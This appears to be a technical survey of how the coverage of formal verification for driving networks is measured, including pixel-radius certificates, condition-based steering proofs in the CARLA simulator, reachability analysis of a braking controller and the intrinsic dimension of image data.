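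To get this speed, a developer has to design and train the network for the purpose. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the architecture behind large language models) certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Certified accuracy also tends to be lower. The best Lipschitz-bounded network in the comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues reached 41.2% on ImageNet at a radius of about 0.14, compared with 56.08% for randomized smoothing on a different architecture.

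Smoothing works with almost any network but needs about 2,000 runs of the network per image. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce this with a proxy certificate, a faster test that stands in for the full one. The proxy test runs the network once on a noisy copy of the image, and the image passes if the score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer runs the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and picks the lowest value at which uncertified images pass the proxy test rarely enough.

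The guarantee limits false approvals, in which the proxy approves an image even though a disturbance within the permitted radius has changed the network's answer. On average over future images, these make up no more than a chosen share α, which is 5% in the main experiments. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the proxy approved 56.11% of images, compared with 70.06% for the full certificate. It needed 51 runs of the network per image, 50 of them to choose the label. At a radius of 0.5, it approved 29.01%, compared with 54.65% for the full certificate.

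The proxy can also serve as a first filter, with the full certificate run only on the images that fail it. At a radius of 0.14, 72.35% of images passed this combined test, which took 829 runs on average. With the full certificate alone, 70.06% passed. The additional 2.29 points are images that passed the proxy but not the full certificate, so they are not a gain in proven robustness.

This guarantee holds only on average, which is a weakness for a car. If fog makes up 2% of driving, the proxy could falsely approve every foggy image and still stay within the 5% limit. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration images and future undisturbed images are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same distribution in no particular order. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose recalibrating on recent images when conditions change, and recommend the method for uses that can tolerate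 a bounded error rate, such as auditing large datasets.

A fast check can also be wrong because of a bug in its code. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found one in an existing Lipschitz-based tool. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The tool then computed a far too small Lipschitz constant and reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

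They wrote a replacement and proved its code correct with a program verifier. Rounding in the network's own arithmetic can still produce false certificates, so *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also bounds how far the rounded outputs can differ from the exact ones anywhere in the ball.

### The certified fraction as availability

If a car checks every image and uses the network's output only when the check passes, the certified fraction is the share of images for which it can use that output. A lower fraction means that the car uses its fallback more often, but the network outputs it does use are no less stable. Whether the car is safe at those times depends on the fallback. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes an automated vehicle with a second perception path that uses no AI and can take over when the main one fails. The vehicle's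 monitors check for malfunctions and unfamiliar scenes, but a failed robustness check could trigger the same switch.

A high certified fraction may still be too low for driving. At 30 frames per second, a fraction of 90% means an average of three failed checks per second. Even the 3% of correctly classified images that Liu and colleagues rejected would mean almost one per second. Averaging one failure per hour would require a fraction of about 99.999%.

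The timing of the failures also matters. If they are isolated, the car might handle each one by reusing the output from a moment earlier. If they all occur in low sun or at tunnel entrances, a fraction of 90% could mean six continuous minutes without the network in every hour, probably when driving is hardest.

A developer can always raise availability by reducing the radius. At a radius of zero, every image passes and the check protects against nothing. A certified fraction is therefore informative only if the developer justifies the radius, for example by measuring how much noise the camera produces.

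## The view that coverage should be counted over driving conditions, and a steering study that does so

A pixel radius is hard to relate to a condition such as fog, which changes almost every pixel a lot but leaves the road where it was. The third way to measure coverage therefore defines the certified set by the condition. The developer proves that the steering is stable at every fog strength from none to dense, rather than for every change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. One proof then covers a range that someone could write into an ODD.

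### From pixel balls to ranges of conditions

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, made an early case for this. They compared a handwritten digit with two altered copies, one brightened and one overlaid with random noise. The brightened copy should obviously keep its class, but the right class for the noisy copy was less clear. Yet the brightened copy was further from the original in the L∞ norm (17.16 against 16.02 on their scale), so any L∞ ball around the original that contains the brightened copy also contains the noisy one. They proposed instead the property that a classifier f satisfies f(T_d(x)) = f(x) for every d in a stated range, where T_d applies a change such as brightening at setting d.

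Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, made such properties easier to check by writing the change as an extra layer at the front of the network. For a brightness shift b and a contrast change c, the layer turns each pixel value x into

min(max((1 + c)x + b, 0), 1).

The verifier now sees a network with two inputs, b and c, instead of thousands.

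For one traffic-sign network, Mohapatra and colleagues measured how far lightness could shift, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), before the proof failed. Enclosing the shifted images in a pixel ball gave an average certified shift of 0.0025. The extra layer raised this to 0.134, and cutting the range into pieces raised it to 0.332. A search for failures found them at an average shift of 0.365, so the proofs covered most of the range up to the true limit.

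Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when one pass of a bound-propagation verifier certifies a set of images, it also certifies every mixture of them. A mixture of a sign at two very different angles can look like another sign, so no single pass can certify a wide range of rotations, and the range must be split into pieces. On the same traffic-sign network, one pass without splitting certified an average of 0.041 degrees, and heavy splitting certified 31.5. In *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) choose the size of each piece based on the verifier's success on earlier pieces. Within 90 minutes, this certified 96% of the largest provable range on average, against 73% for equal pieces.

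Condition ranges and pixel radii can also rank networks differently. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) modelled haze as a blend of each pixel with a fixed fog colour. For one speed-limit sign, a pixel change of 0.002 was enough to fool the first network and 0.006 to fool the second, so by that measure the second was three times as robust. The first network withstood more haze, however, up to a strength of 0.623 compared with 0.525 for the second.

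The haze that Paterson and colleagues used also shows how a range can extend past the point where a proof is meaningful. At full strength, haze turns every picture the same flat colour, and two of the networks they tested classified that colour as a particular speed limit. Signs showing that limit therefore seemed almost immune to haze.

Snow and motion blur have no such simple formula. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) instead trained a generative network to produce the altered images and verified the classifier and generator as one network. They point out that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) did something similar for driving controllers, using a generator trained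 on simulator images that included changes in brightness and motion blur.

Describing the set by driving conditions doesn't guarantee that much of it can be certified. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, argue that verification has to handle the disturbances within an ODD, including camera movement. They derived how a flat object such as a road sign changes in the image as the camera turns or shifts, and tried to verify networks over ranges of up to 5 degrees or 1 metre. They certified none of 100 traffic-sign images for any of six kinds of movement, although 178 of the 600 attempts timed out. For a network that detects runways, they certified 16% of images for shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*,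 carry ranges of this kind through a system's motion over time.

### Two roads and four steering networks

Ghalan and colleagues apply the condition-based view to steering. They trained small networks to steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each network receives the front camera's image and outputs a steering command, while an ordinary controller holds the speed at 20 mph. The car drives a highway loop in both directions and a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial with tighter bends. An expert controller steers through the arterial's two intersections, which the study excludes from every measurement.

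Each road has two networks. The clear-trained network learned only from clear conditions, and the mixed-trained network learned from clear, fog, night and low sun. Low sun is the strongest disturbance on the arterial, where the terrain puts the whole road in shadow with no artificial light, whereas at night the car's headlights come on.

Bound propagation takes more computation on larger networks, so Ghalan and colleagues first trained a larger network for each road and then trained smaller ones to imitate it. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 neurons. The arterial networks, which needed larger images to drive acceptably, have 50,944 and 101,888.

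The set to verify starts from pairs of images. At each of a series of camera positions along the road, called poses, the simulator renders one image in clear conditions and one in, say, fog. The blends between them are

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 the fog is at full strength. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same kind of line between a clear digit and a foggy one, and adjusts a network until the network provably classifies every blend correctly. Ghalan and colleagues took both the clear and the foggy images from the simulator because their networks reacted far more strongly to fog from a formula than to the simulator's own fog. They had to leave out rain because CARLA renders it with an element that varies randomly over time.

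At each pose, the verifier bounds Δ(s), the steering command on the blend minus the command on the clear image. It divides the range of s into 16 sub-intervals, bounds Δ(s) on each, and keeps the worst bound. With four sub-intervals, one bound was 1.07 times the tolerance. A more elaborate bounding algorithm took far longer and barely improved the bounds.

### From lane width to a steering tolerance

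The tolerance is the steering error that would use up the 0.668 metres of free space beside the car, which is half the difference between the lane's width of 3.5 metres and the car's 2.164. A constant steering error of Δδ radians gradually turns the car away from the lane's direction, so its sideways drift grows with the square of time:

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L).

Here v is the speed (8.94 metres per second), L is the distance between the axles (3.005 metres), and T is how long the error lasts. For a drift of 0.668 metres in 1.85 seconds, Δδ is 0.0147 radians, which is 0.0120 of the 70-degree steering limit.

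Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the steering error at which laps on the highway began to leave the lane, rather than measuring it as a property of the car. They then used the same value on the arterial. They found that T could vary by a factor of 1.7 without changing any highway verdict.

The tolerance applies to the average of Δ over all P poses on a lap. A network receives a certificate if

|Δ₁(s₁) + Δ₂(s₂) + … + Δ_P(s_P)| / P ≤ 0.0120

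for every choice of the strengths s₁ to s_P, which may differ from pose to pose. The reason for averaging is that a jerk in one direction followed at once by a jerk in the other barely moves the car. When Ghalan and colleagues tried judging each network by its worst single frame, the test rejected networks that drove cleanly.

However, averaging over a whole lap can hide errors that last much longer than a jerk. The arterial has 133 poses, 1.6 seconds apart. Suppose fog pushes the steering left by five times the tolerance at ten poses in a row and has no effect elsewhere. The average error is 50/133 of the tolerance, or about 0.38, so the network passes. But by the drift formula, an error of that size would use up the room in the lane in 0.83 seconds, and this one lasts about 16 seconds. The certificate is a proof about average steering on recorded images. Only the comparison with actual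 laps can show how well it predicts lane-keeping.

### Verdicts beside the laps

Ghalan and colleagues drove three laps for each combination of network and condition. The table gives the car's maximum distance from the centre of its lane, against a limit of 0.668 metres, and the result of the proof. It omits the four clear-condition cases, whose certificates are empty because Δ is zero by definition.

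| Road | Network | Condition | Furthest from centre | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear-trained | Fog | 0.40 m | Yes |
| Highway | Clear-trained | Night | Left lane | No |
| Highway | Clear-trained | Low sun | Left lane | No |
| Highway | Mixed-trained | Fog | 0.11 m | Yes |
| Highway | Mixed-trained | Night | 0.26 m | Yes |
| Highway | Mixed-trained | Low sun | 0.16 m | Yes |
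| Arterial | Clear-trained | Fog | Left lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear-trained | Night | Left lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear-trained | Low sun | Left lane | No |
| Arterial | Mixed-trained | Fog | 0.59 m | No |
| Arterial | Mixed-trained | Night | 0.30 m | No |
| Arterial | Mixed-trained | Low sun | 0.67 m | Yes |

The proof and the laps agree in 10 of the 12 cases, and no network with a certificate left its lane. The six agreements on the highway are weaker evidence than the four on the arterial, because the highway results were used in setting the test. In low sun on the arterial, the certified mixed-trained network used all 0.668 metres of its room, to within rounding.

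With the clear-trained network on the arterial, the average steering deviation was largest at strengths between the two rendered images. It peaked at 1.01 times the tolerance in fog, at s = 0.41, and at 1.87 times in low sun, at s = 0.60. At full strength, it was 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times in low sun, so a check of the rendered conditions alone would have passed both.

These networks are piecewise linear, so as s increases, the steering command follows a chain of straight segments and can peak in the middle. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives an algorithm that finds every segment exactly, in a few seconds even for large image classifiers.

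The low-sun peak is well outside the tolerance, but the fog peak is only slightly outside it. The tolerance depends on the square of T, so lowering T by about 1% would bring the fog peak back inside.

Ghalan and colleagues also attribute the failed laps, in which the car left its lane every time, to these peaks. This doesn't follow, because the simulator applied the condition at full strength on those laps, so the car never encountered a blend at 0.41 or 0.60. At full strength, the average deviation was within the tolerance, yet the car still left its lane. Errors on different stretches may have cancelled out in the average, or the car may have drifted to positions where the camera's view no longer matched the recorded images. Nobody has yet run laps at the intermediate strengths, but Ghalan and colleagues plan to.

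### Two refusals that were not mistakes

Ghalan and colleagues found counterexamples for both disagreements, which are fog and night with the mixed-trained network on the arterial. By choosing a different strength at each pose, they pushed the average deviation to 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and, in the other direction, to 1.210 times the tolerance at night. No sound verifier could therefore have certified either case, however tight its bounds.

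No single strength took the average outside the tolerance, which is consistent with the clean laps, where the strength never varied. Letting the strength vary may make the proof too strict, depending on the condition. Fog comes in patches, so a proof that allowed only one strength per lap would leave out a real condition. But the property also lets the scene change from clear to dense fog and back, or from day to night, between poses 14 metres apart. A property that limited how quickly the strength could change would be closer to real weather, and the mixed-trained network might satisfy it.

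These two verdicts also depend on the fitted value of T. At 1.68 seconds instead of 1.85, both counterexamples would fall within the tolerance.

Ghalan and colleagues attribute the poorer results on the arterial to the road itself. They trained sixteen more mixed-trained networks, using eight random seeds at each of two widths, and none passed a somewhat stricter driving test there. Even the larger network that the small ones imitate used 70–77% of the available room in fog. Certificates for the highway therefore provide little evidence about the arterial, even though the car, camera and weather are the same.

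### What the proofs cover

For each condition on the arterial, the proof covers every way of assigning the 133 poses strengths from 0 to 1. Ghalan and colleagues note that testing ten strengths at each pose would make 10^133 combinations, far too many to drive, while the proof takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

The comparison with 10^133 combinations describes driving fairly but overstates the difficulty of the calculation. The average is a sum with one term per pose, so maximizing each term separately maximizes the average. The verifier therefore needs 133 × 16 = 2,128 bounds, not 10^133. Without any proof, a developer could find the worst of the 10^133 combinations exactly by running the network on ten blends at each pose, a total of 1,330 images. The proof adds coverage of the infinitely many blend strengths between those ten.

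The proof covers only the recorded camera positions. A camera half a metre to the left of one, or halfway to the next, would capture an image that is on none of the lines. The proof also leaves out combinations of conditions, such as fog at night, which Ghalan and colleagues list as future work.

Even for one condition at one pose, a blend differs slightly from a weaker version of the condition. In the standard model of fog, the light from an object fades exponentially with distance. Suppose dense fog lets through 61% of the light from a nearby car and 14% from a distant one. Fog half as dense lets through 78% and 37%. Matching the nearby car takes a blend at s = 0.56, and matching the distant one takes s = 0.73, so no single blend matches both. A blend of day and night is even less natural, since it looks like a double exposure with faint daylight and faint headlights rather than like dusk.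 The number s also has no unit, such as metres of visibility, that a developer could copy into an ODD.

By the two earlier measures, these proofs cover almost nothing. The lines have no volume in pixel space, and they contain only a tiny share of the possible 8-bit images. Along one line, each of the 7,056 values in an 84-by-28 image can change level at most 255 times, so the line passes through at most about 1.8 million different images. This is about 10^-16986 of all possible images of that size, whereas a single L∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains up to 10^-8310 of them. The covered fraction is also practically zero, because a little sensor noise moves a new photograph off the line.

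People who favour condition-based proofs don't regard the missing volume as a loss. Durand and colleagues point out that most of pixel space is noise, and that a ball wide enough to contain a real change of scene includes so many irrelevant images that the proof usually fails. For Ghalan and colleagues, the hard part of verifying a driving network is describing the disturbance, not computing the bounds. On this view, it is better to cover a thin set of relevant images than a larger set of mostly irrelevant ones. This argument is convincing for static but less so for sensor noise, which real cameras produce and a proof confined to a line ignores.

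Measuring by conditions makes the covered set look much larger, but only in the direction of fog strength. We can draw the arterial in fog as a rectangle, with position along the road on the horizontal axis and fog strength on the vertical. If every pose had a certificate, the proofs would fill 133 vertical lines, covering 100% of the fog strengths at those positions. They would still have no area, because nothing has been proved about the 14 metres of road between neighbouring lines. To cover any area, a proof has to hold over a range of positions as well as a range of strengths.

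## Proofs over ranges of speed and distance in a braking system

To prove something about the road between two recorded camera positions, a verifier needs a description of the images a camera would take there. One solution is to train a network to generate images from numbers such as the distance to the car ahead. The domain is then a box of vehicle states, and coverage is the share of the box that the proofs cover.

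### Replacing the camera

No formula describes every image that shows a car 5 metres ahead, so a developer can't prove that a network recognises the car in all of them. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) prove a narrower claim, about every image that one particular generator can produce for a car at that distance. Their generator is a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Its inputs are the distance and a few latent variables, extra numbers that represent whatever else varies between images, such as lighting.

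The approach comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), which applied it to an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway. Putting a generator in front of the aircraft's controller reduced the verifier's input from a 128-pixel image to the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and the generator's latent variables.

In the braking problem that Cai and colleagues study, a car approaches a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the distance d, from 0 to 60 metres, and the speed v, from 0 to 30 metres per second (67 mph). Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32 image, and another turns this estimate and the true speed into a brake command u between 0 and 1. The state then changes to

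d′ = d − 0.05v and v′ = v − 0.05 × (2.53 + 5.40u).

The car therefore slows at 2.53 m/s² with no braking and at 7.93 m/s² with full braking. The property to prove is that the car stops before d reaches zero. This is a claim about safety, not only about stability as in a local robustness certificate.

Cai and colleagues divide the box into 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. A cell counts as verified if the car stops in time from every state in it, whatever images the generator produces within its permitted range. It counts as falsified if a simulation from at least one state in it ends in a collision, and as unresolved otherwise. All three verdicts depend on how well the generator represents real images.

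### Why 38% of the box stayed unresolved

Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations from each cell and found collisions from 3,463 cells. For each remaining cell, they computed the range of states the car could reach after one time step and rounded it outwards to whole cells. They then marked every cell that could lead to a collision, and kept marking cells that could lead to a marked cell until there were no more to mark. The unmarked cells were safe.

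This method verified no cells, even those where the car was 60 metres away and barely moving. In a cell with speeds from 0 to 0.3 m/s, light braking may slow the car by only about 0.13 m/s in one step. A car that started at 0.3 m/s is then still in the slowest row of cells, and rounding restores the full range of speeds up to 0.3 m/s. The car has moved at most 1.5 centimetres, but if it began at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle, it is now in the next cell. In the analysis, the car therefore never stops and advances a whole cell every step until it hits the obstacle.

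The remedy was to chain copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion into one larger network that covers several steps, and to round only at the end. Chaining two steps verified 384 cells, and chaining three verified 2,669. This left 3,868 cells unresolved, or 38.68% of the box. Longer chains made the network too large to verify in practical time.

Cai and colleagues also tried updating the brake command less often, so that each step covered more time and they had to round less often. At 10 updates per second, three-step chains verified 5,739 cells and left 7.4% of the box unresolved. At 5 updates per second, they verified 6,035 and left 3.5%. But the slower controllers braked slightly worse. The number of cells with collisions rose from 3,463 at the original rate to 3,521 at 10 updates per second and 3,617 at 5. The proven share more than doubled while the car became less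 safe, so a coverage figure is a poor way to choose between controllers.

### A procedure that resolves every greyscale cell

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call scalability the central obstacle to verifying networks that control moving systems. Their method links all the time steps in one graph and lets the verifier split either a range of states or an individual neuron's range where the bounds are too loose. A more recent procedure from this line of research resolves the whole greyscale braking problem at the original 20 updates per second.

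The procedure starts by looking for failures, since no proof can succeed in a cell that contains one. It runs 5,000 random simulations per cell, followed by more targeted sampling. This falsified 3,464 cells, one more than Cai and colleagues found.

For each remaining cell, the procedure bounds the car's distance and speed at each successive time step. Suppose a cell covers distances from 30.0 to 30.6 metres and speeds from 12.0 to 12.3 m/s, and the verifier finds that every possible image leads to a brake command between 0.2 and 0.3. After one step, the distance is between 29.39 and 30.00 metres and the speed is between 11.79 and 12.12 m/s. Both ranges are slightly wider than before, and they keep widening as the procedure continues for up to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. The proof succeeds if the upper bound on speed reaches zero while the lower bound on distance is still positive.

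If the bounds are too wide, the procedure adjusts the straight lines that bound each neuron and then splits the cell into 4, 16 or 36 smaller cells. Each smaller cell produces a narrower range of images and so a narrower range of brake commands. The original cell counts as verified only if all the smaller cells do.

Splitting doesn't remove every source of looseness. A car may brake harder when it is closer to the obstacle, but using separate ranges for distance and braking loses this connection and allows the shortest distance to occur with the weakest braking. Symbolic analysis keeps the connection by writing later states in terms of the starting state.

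Backward analysis starts from the collision instead and finds the earlier states that could lead to it. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes how to combine the two directions. The verifier bounds the first part of the drive forwards and the last part backwards, and the car is safe if the two sets of states do not overlap. For example, a car travelling at 5 m/s in this model stops within 5.1 metres even without braking. Once the forward bounds show that the car is travelling slower than 5 m/s with more than 5.1 metres left, the verifier does not need to follow it to a standstill.

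The backward set must include every state from which some image or disturbance could lead to a collision. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this set from the set of states certain to reach a target, which a verifier needs to prove that a system reaches its goal. Running a network backwards is difficult, so most earlier work used forward analysis alone.

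The table shows how many cells each step settled.

| Step | Greyscale version | Colour version |
|---|---|---|
| Search for failures | 3,464 falsified | 3,498 falsified |
| Forward bounds | 2,208 verified | 305 verified |
| Tighter bounds and splitting | 551 verified | 156 verified |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 verified | 0 verified |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 verified | 4,216 verified |
| **Total verified** | **6,536** | **4,677** |
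| **Unresolved** | **0** | **1,825** |

The greyscale version took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already verified took less than 10 GPU-hours, and nearly all the remaining time was spent on the cells they had left unresolved. The last fifth of the box took about 880 GPU-hours. The verifier computed its bounds in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, without a guarantee against rounding errors in the software library it used.

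The colour version has used 550 GPU-hours so far. The procedure has not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells, so the gap is mostly unfinished work rather than failed proofs. If the last cells are as slow to analyse as they were in greyscale, the full run will take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

The colour result also concerns a different system from the one Cai and colleagues released. Their colour generator was too large to verify on the processor used, so a smaller image model that takes the height of the sun as an input replaced it. A convolutional network also replaced the original distance estimator, which used attention, the mechanism behind transformers.

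That substitution made the proofs easier but the distance estimates less accurate. With a limit of 10 GPU-hours per network, the procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention-based network of the original size. The average error in estimated distance was 0.384 metres for the convolutional network and 0.166 metres for the attention-based one. The slower brake updates had also allowed more proofs but made the system worse at its task.

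### Resolved cells and safe cells

A resolved cell has a verdict, but that verdict can be that the car crashes. Using the resolved share as coverage in a safety case would therefore count known collisions as evidence of safety. In the greyscale version, 100% of the box is resolved but only 65.36% is verified. In the colour version, 81.75% is resolved and 46.77% is verified.

A falsified cell may also contain safe states. For example, the cell from 25.2 to 25.8 metres and from 19.8 to 20.1 m/s contains both safe and unsafe states. Under full braking, a car at 19.8 m/s with 25.8 metres left stops with about 0.6 metres to spare. But a car at 20.1 m/s with 25.2 metres left can't stop in time, so this cell would be falsified even with a perfect driver.

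The grid is fine enough that this makes little difference to the total. If more speed or less distance never turns a collision into a safe stop, the boundary between safe and unsafe states is a single rising curve, which can cross at most 199 cells of a 100 × 100 grid. The safe share of the greyscale box would then lie between 65.36% and 67.35%.

Most of the falsified cells provide little information about the network. With full braking from the first instant, a car at speed v needs about v²/15.86 + 0.025v metres to stop. By this formula, about 3,300 cells contain a state from which no controller could avoid a collision.

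Many of the verified cells provide little evidence about the network. Because the model slows the car at 2.53 m/s² even when the brake command is zero, the car needs at most v²/5.06 + 0.025v metres to stop, whatever the network does. About 3,800 cells lie entirely beyond that distance. This bound therefore proves more cells safe than the 2,669 that Cai and colleagues verified, although their method also applies to systems without such a simple formula.

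This leaves about 2,900 cells in which the network's braking decides the outcome. The newer procedure falsified about 150 of them and verified about 2,750, or about 95%, compared with 65% for the whole box.

### Certified volume as the objective

A grid treats every cell alike, though large parts of a box may be easy to prove and others impossible. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, since revised in 2026, instead start with the whole box and split it as they go. Their aim is to make

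(total volume of certified cells) / (volume of the box)

as large as possible within a fixed computing time.

For each cell, the verifier bounds a score that is positive when the property holds and negative when it fails. In the braking problem, the car must stop within 3.5 metres of the vehicle ahead without hitting it, so the score is the smaller of two numbers: the shortest distance between the vehicles during the drive, and 3.5 metres minus the final distance. If the lower bound on the score is positive, every state in the cell satisfies the property. If the upper bound is negative, every state violates it. Both kinds of cell count as certified here, and the rest are unknown.

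This accounting is stricter than that of the 100 × 100 grid, where one collision is enough to resolve a cell even if most of the cell is safe. Geng and colleagues leave a cell with both safe and unsafe states unknown, however many collisions they find, so an ordinary boundary between those states always leaves some of the box uncertified.

A cell is called mixed if no single verdict is true of all of it. Better bounds can't certify a mixed cell, so the only useful step is to cut it near the boundary between outcomes. A loose cell has the same outcome throughout, but the computed bounds are too wide to show it. Cutting it helps by narrowing the range of images, wherever the boundary lies.

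The verifier alone can't distinguish between the kinds of unknown cell, so Geng and colleagues simulate 1,000 drives and fit a statistical model that predicts the score across the box. If the predicted score changes sign within a cell, they treat the cell as mixed and cut it along the dimension where the prediction varies most. They also use the model to put large cells that look easy to certify at the front of the queue. A wrong prediction wastes time but can't produce a false certificate, since every verdict still comes from the verifier.

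When the bounds for a cell are loose, the method tries cutting each dimension in half, simulates a drive from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the two drives' control commands. It then cuts the cell along the dimension with the largest total. This rule is based on the finding that the image generator and controller together cause 67% to 78% of the excess width of the bounds on average, with the equations of motion causing the rest.

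The rule made the largest difference for cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a moving cart balances a pole. Its four dimensions are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright for 20 steps. After 800 seconds, cutting every dimension of each cell left 21.88% of the box unknown. Always cutting the widest dimension left 17.94%, and the new rule left 8.18%.

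Much of the gain comes from cutting the box along the cart's velocity. Velocity hardly affects whether the pole falls within 20 steps and isn't visible in a single image, but it changes where the cart appears in later images and so widens the range of commands. The new rule made 34% of its cuts along this dimension, compared with 6% for a rule that followed only the predicted score, which left 63.36% of the box unknown.

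The braking system was harder to verify. Geng and colleagues trained a controller on images from the CARLA simulator and varied brake strength and deceleration without braking, as well as distance and speed. The two added parameters together represent brake wear and road friction. In the same 800 seconds, their method left 55.55% of the box unknown, compared with 60.96% for the next best rule. About 80% of sampled states satisfied the property, so most of the unknown volume probably consists of cells where the verifier's bounds were too loose or cells it never reached.

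The box was also small, with distances from 6 to 8 metres and speeds from 6 to 6.4 m/s. Its area in those two dimensions equals that of 4.4 cells in the 100 × 100 grid. The comparison is uneven because Geng and colleagues used minutes on an ordinary processor, while the grid took hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. Their generator also has no latent variables and produces exactly one image for each distance and speed. This makes the bounds much tighter, but the proofs allow for no variation in lighting or background.

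### The cost of each added parameter

If every parameter has 100 divisions, a box with k parameters has 100^k cells, so each new parameter multiplies the number of cells by 100. The greyscale problem took an average of 0.104 GPU-hours per cell. The table keeps this time per cell constant, which is optimistic because a generator that handles more conditions would probably be larger.

| Parameters | Cells | Computing time at the greyscale rate |
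|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| 3 | 1 million | 12 GPU-years |
| 4 | 100 million | 1,200 GPU-years |
| 5 | 10 billion | 119,000 GPU-years |
| 8 | 10^16 | 119 billion GPU-years |

With 1,000 graphics processors, three parameters would take about four days, four would take more than a year, and five would take more than a century.

Real braking systems must handle more than five parameters. SEMA News quotes the US road-safety regulator as saying that its rule on automatic emergency braking requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. Cars must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when such a collision is imminent, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The benchmark's speeds end at 67 mph, and its obstacle is always a stationary vehicle. Adding the speed and deceleration of the vehicle ahead, road friction, slope, the height of the sun and fog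 strength would bring the total to eight parameters, not counting discrete attributes such as the type of road.

Uneven splitting reduces the computation needed. A full grid at the smallest cell size that Geng and colleagues allow in four dimensions would have 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, cells. They needed only 11,830 verifier calls to certify 91.82% of the cart-pole box, because many cells could stay large.

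The boundary between safe and unsafe states limits the saving, because cells there have to be small. Suppose that, as each parameter increases, the risk of collision either always rises or always falls. With 100 divisions per parameter, the boundary can then cross up to 199 cells in two dimensions, 29,701 in three and about 3.9 million in four. Each added parameter can therefore multiply the number of boundary cells by more than 100, even if the verifier settles everything else in a few large pieces.

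A developer can also leave a parameter undivided and have every proof cover its whole range. Cai and colleagues treat their four latent variables this way, but each varies only between −0.01 and 0.01. A wider range, such as lighting from noon to dusk, produces more varied images and looser bounds, which the developer then has to tighten by splitting.

Holding a parameter fixed, as the benchmark does with the speed of the vehicle ahead, takes the least computation. The proofs then apply only at that value, so even a complete set of proofs for stationary vehicles would cover 0% of the volume of a box that also included moving ones.

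## Whether certified balls could ever cover the set of realistic images

Proofs over speed and distance apply only to the images that one generator can produce, while norm balls around real photographs don't require a generator. These balls fill almost none of pixel space, but realistic images may fill so little of it that a finite number of balls could cover them all. Whether anyone could certify that many balls depends on how many independent ways realistic images vary and how far apart the images are compared with the certified radii.

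### Estimating the dimension of realistic images

The intrinsic dimension of the data manifold is the number of independent directions in which realistic images vary locally. For example, photographs of one object have an intrinsic dimension of 3 if only the camera's pan, the camera's tilt and the lamp's brightness change, regardless of how many pixels each photograph contains.

Most estimates of dimension use the distances between neighbouring images. If sample points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a flat surface the number quadruples, and in k dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^k. In high dimensions, an image's nearest neighbours are therefore almost equally far from it.

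Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used an estimator based on this effect. If an image's K nearest neighbours lie at distances T₁ to T_K, in increasing order, the estimated dimension at that image is

(K − 1) / [ln(T_K/T₁) + ln(T_K/T₂) + … + ln(T_K/T_(K−1))].

Three neighbours at distances 8, 9 and 10 give an estimate of about 6, while distances of 9.6, 9.8 and 10 give about 33. The method then averages over many images.

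Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension at 7 to 13 for MNIST digits, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, using between 3 and 20 neighbours. Each ImageNet image contains 150,528 values. They checked the method on pictures from an image generator with all but ten inputs fixed, which could vary in at most ten ways, and the estimates settled at around 10.

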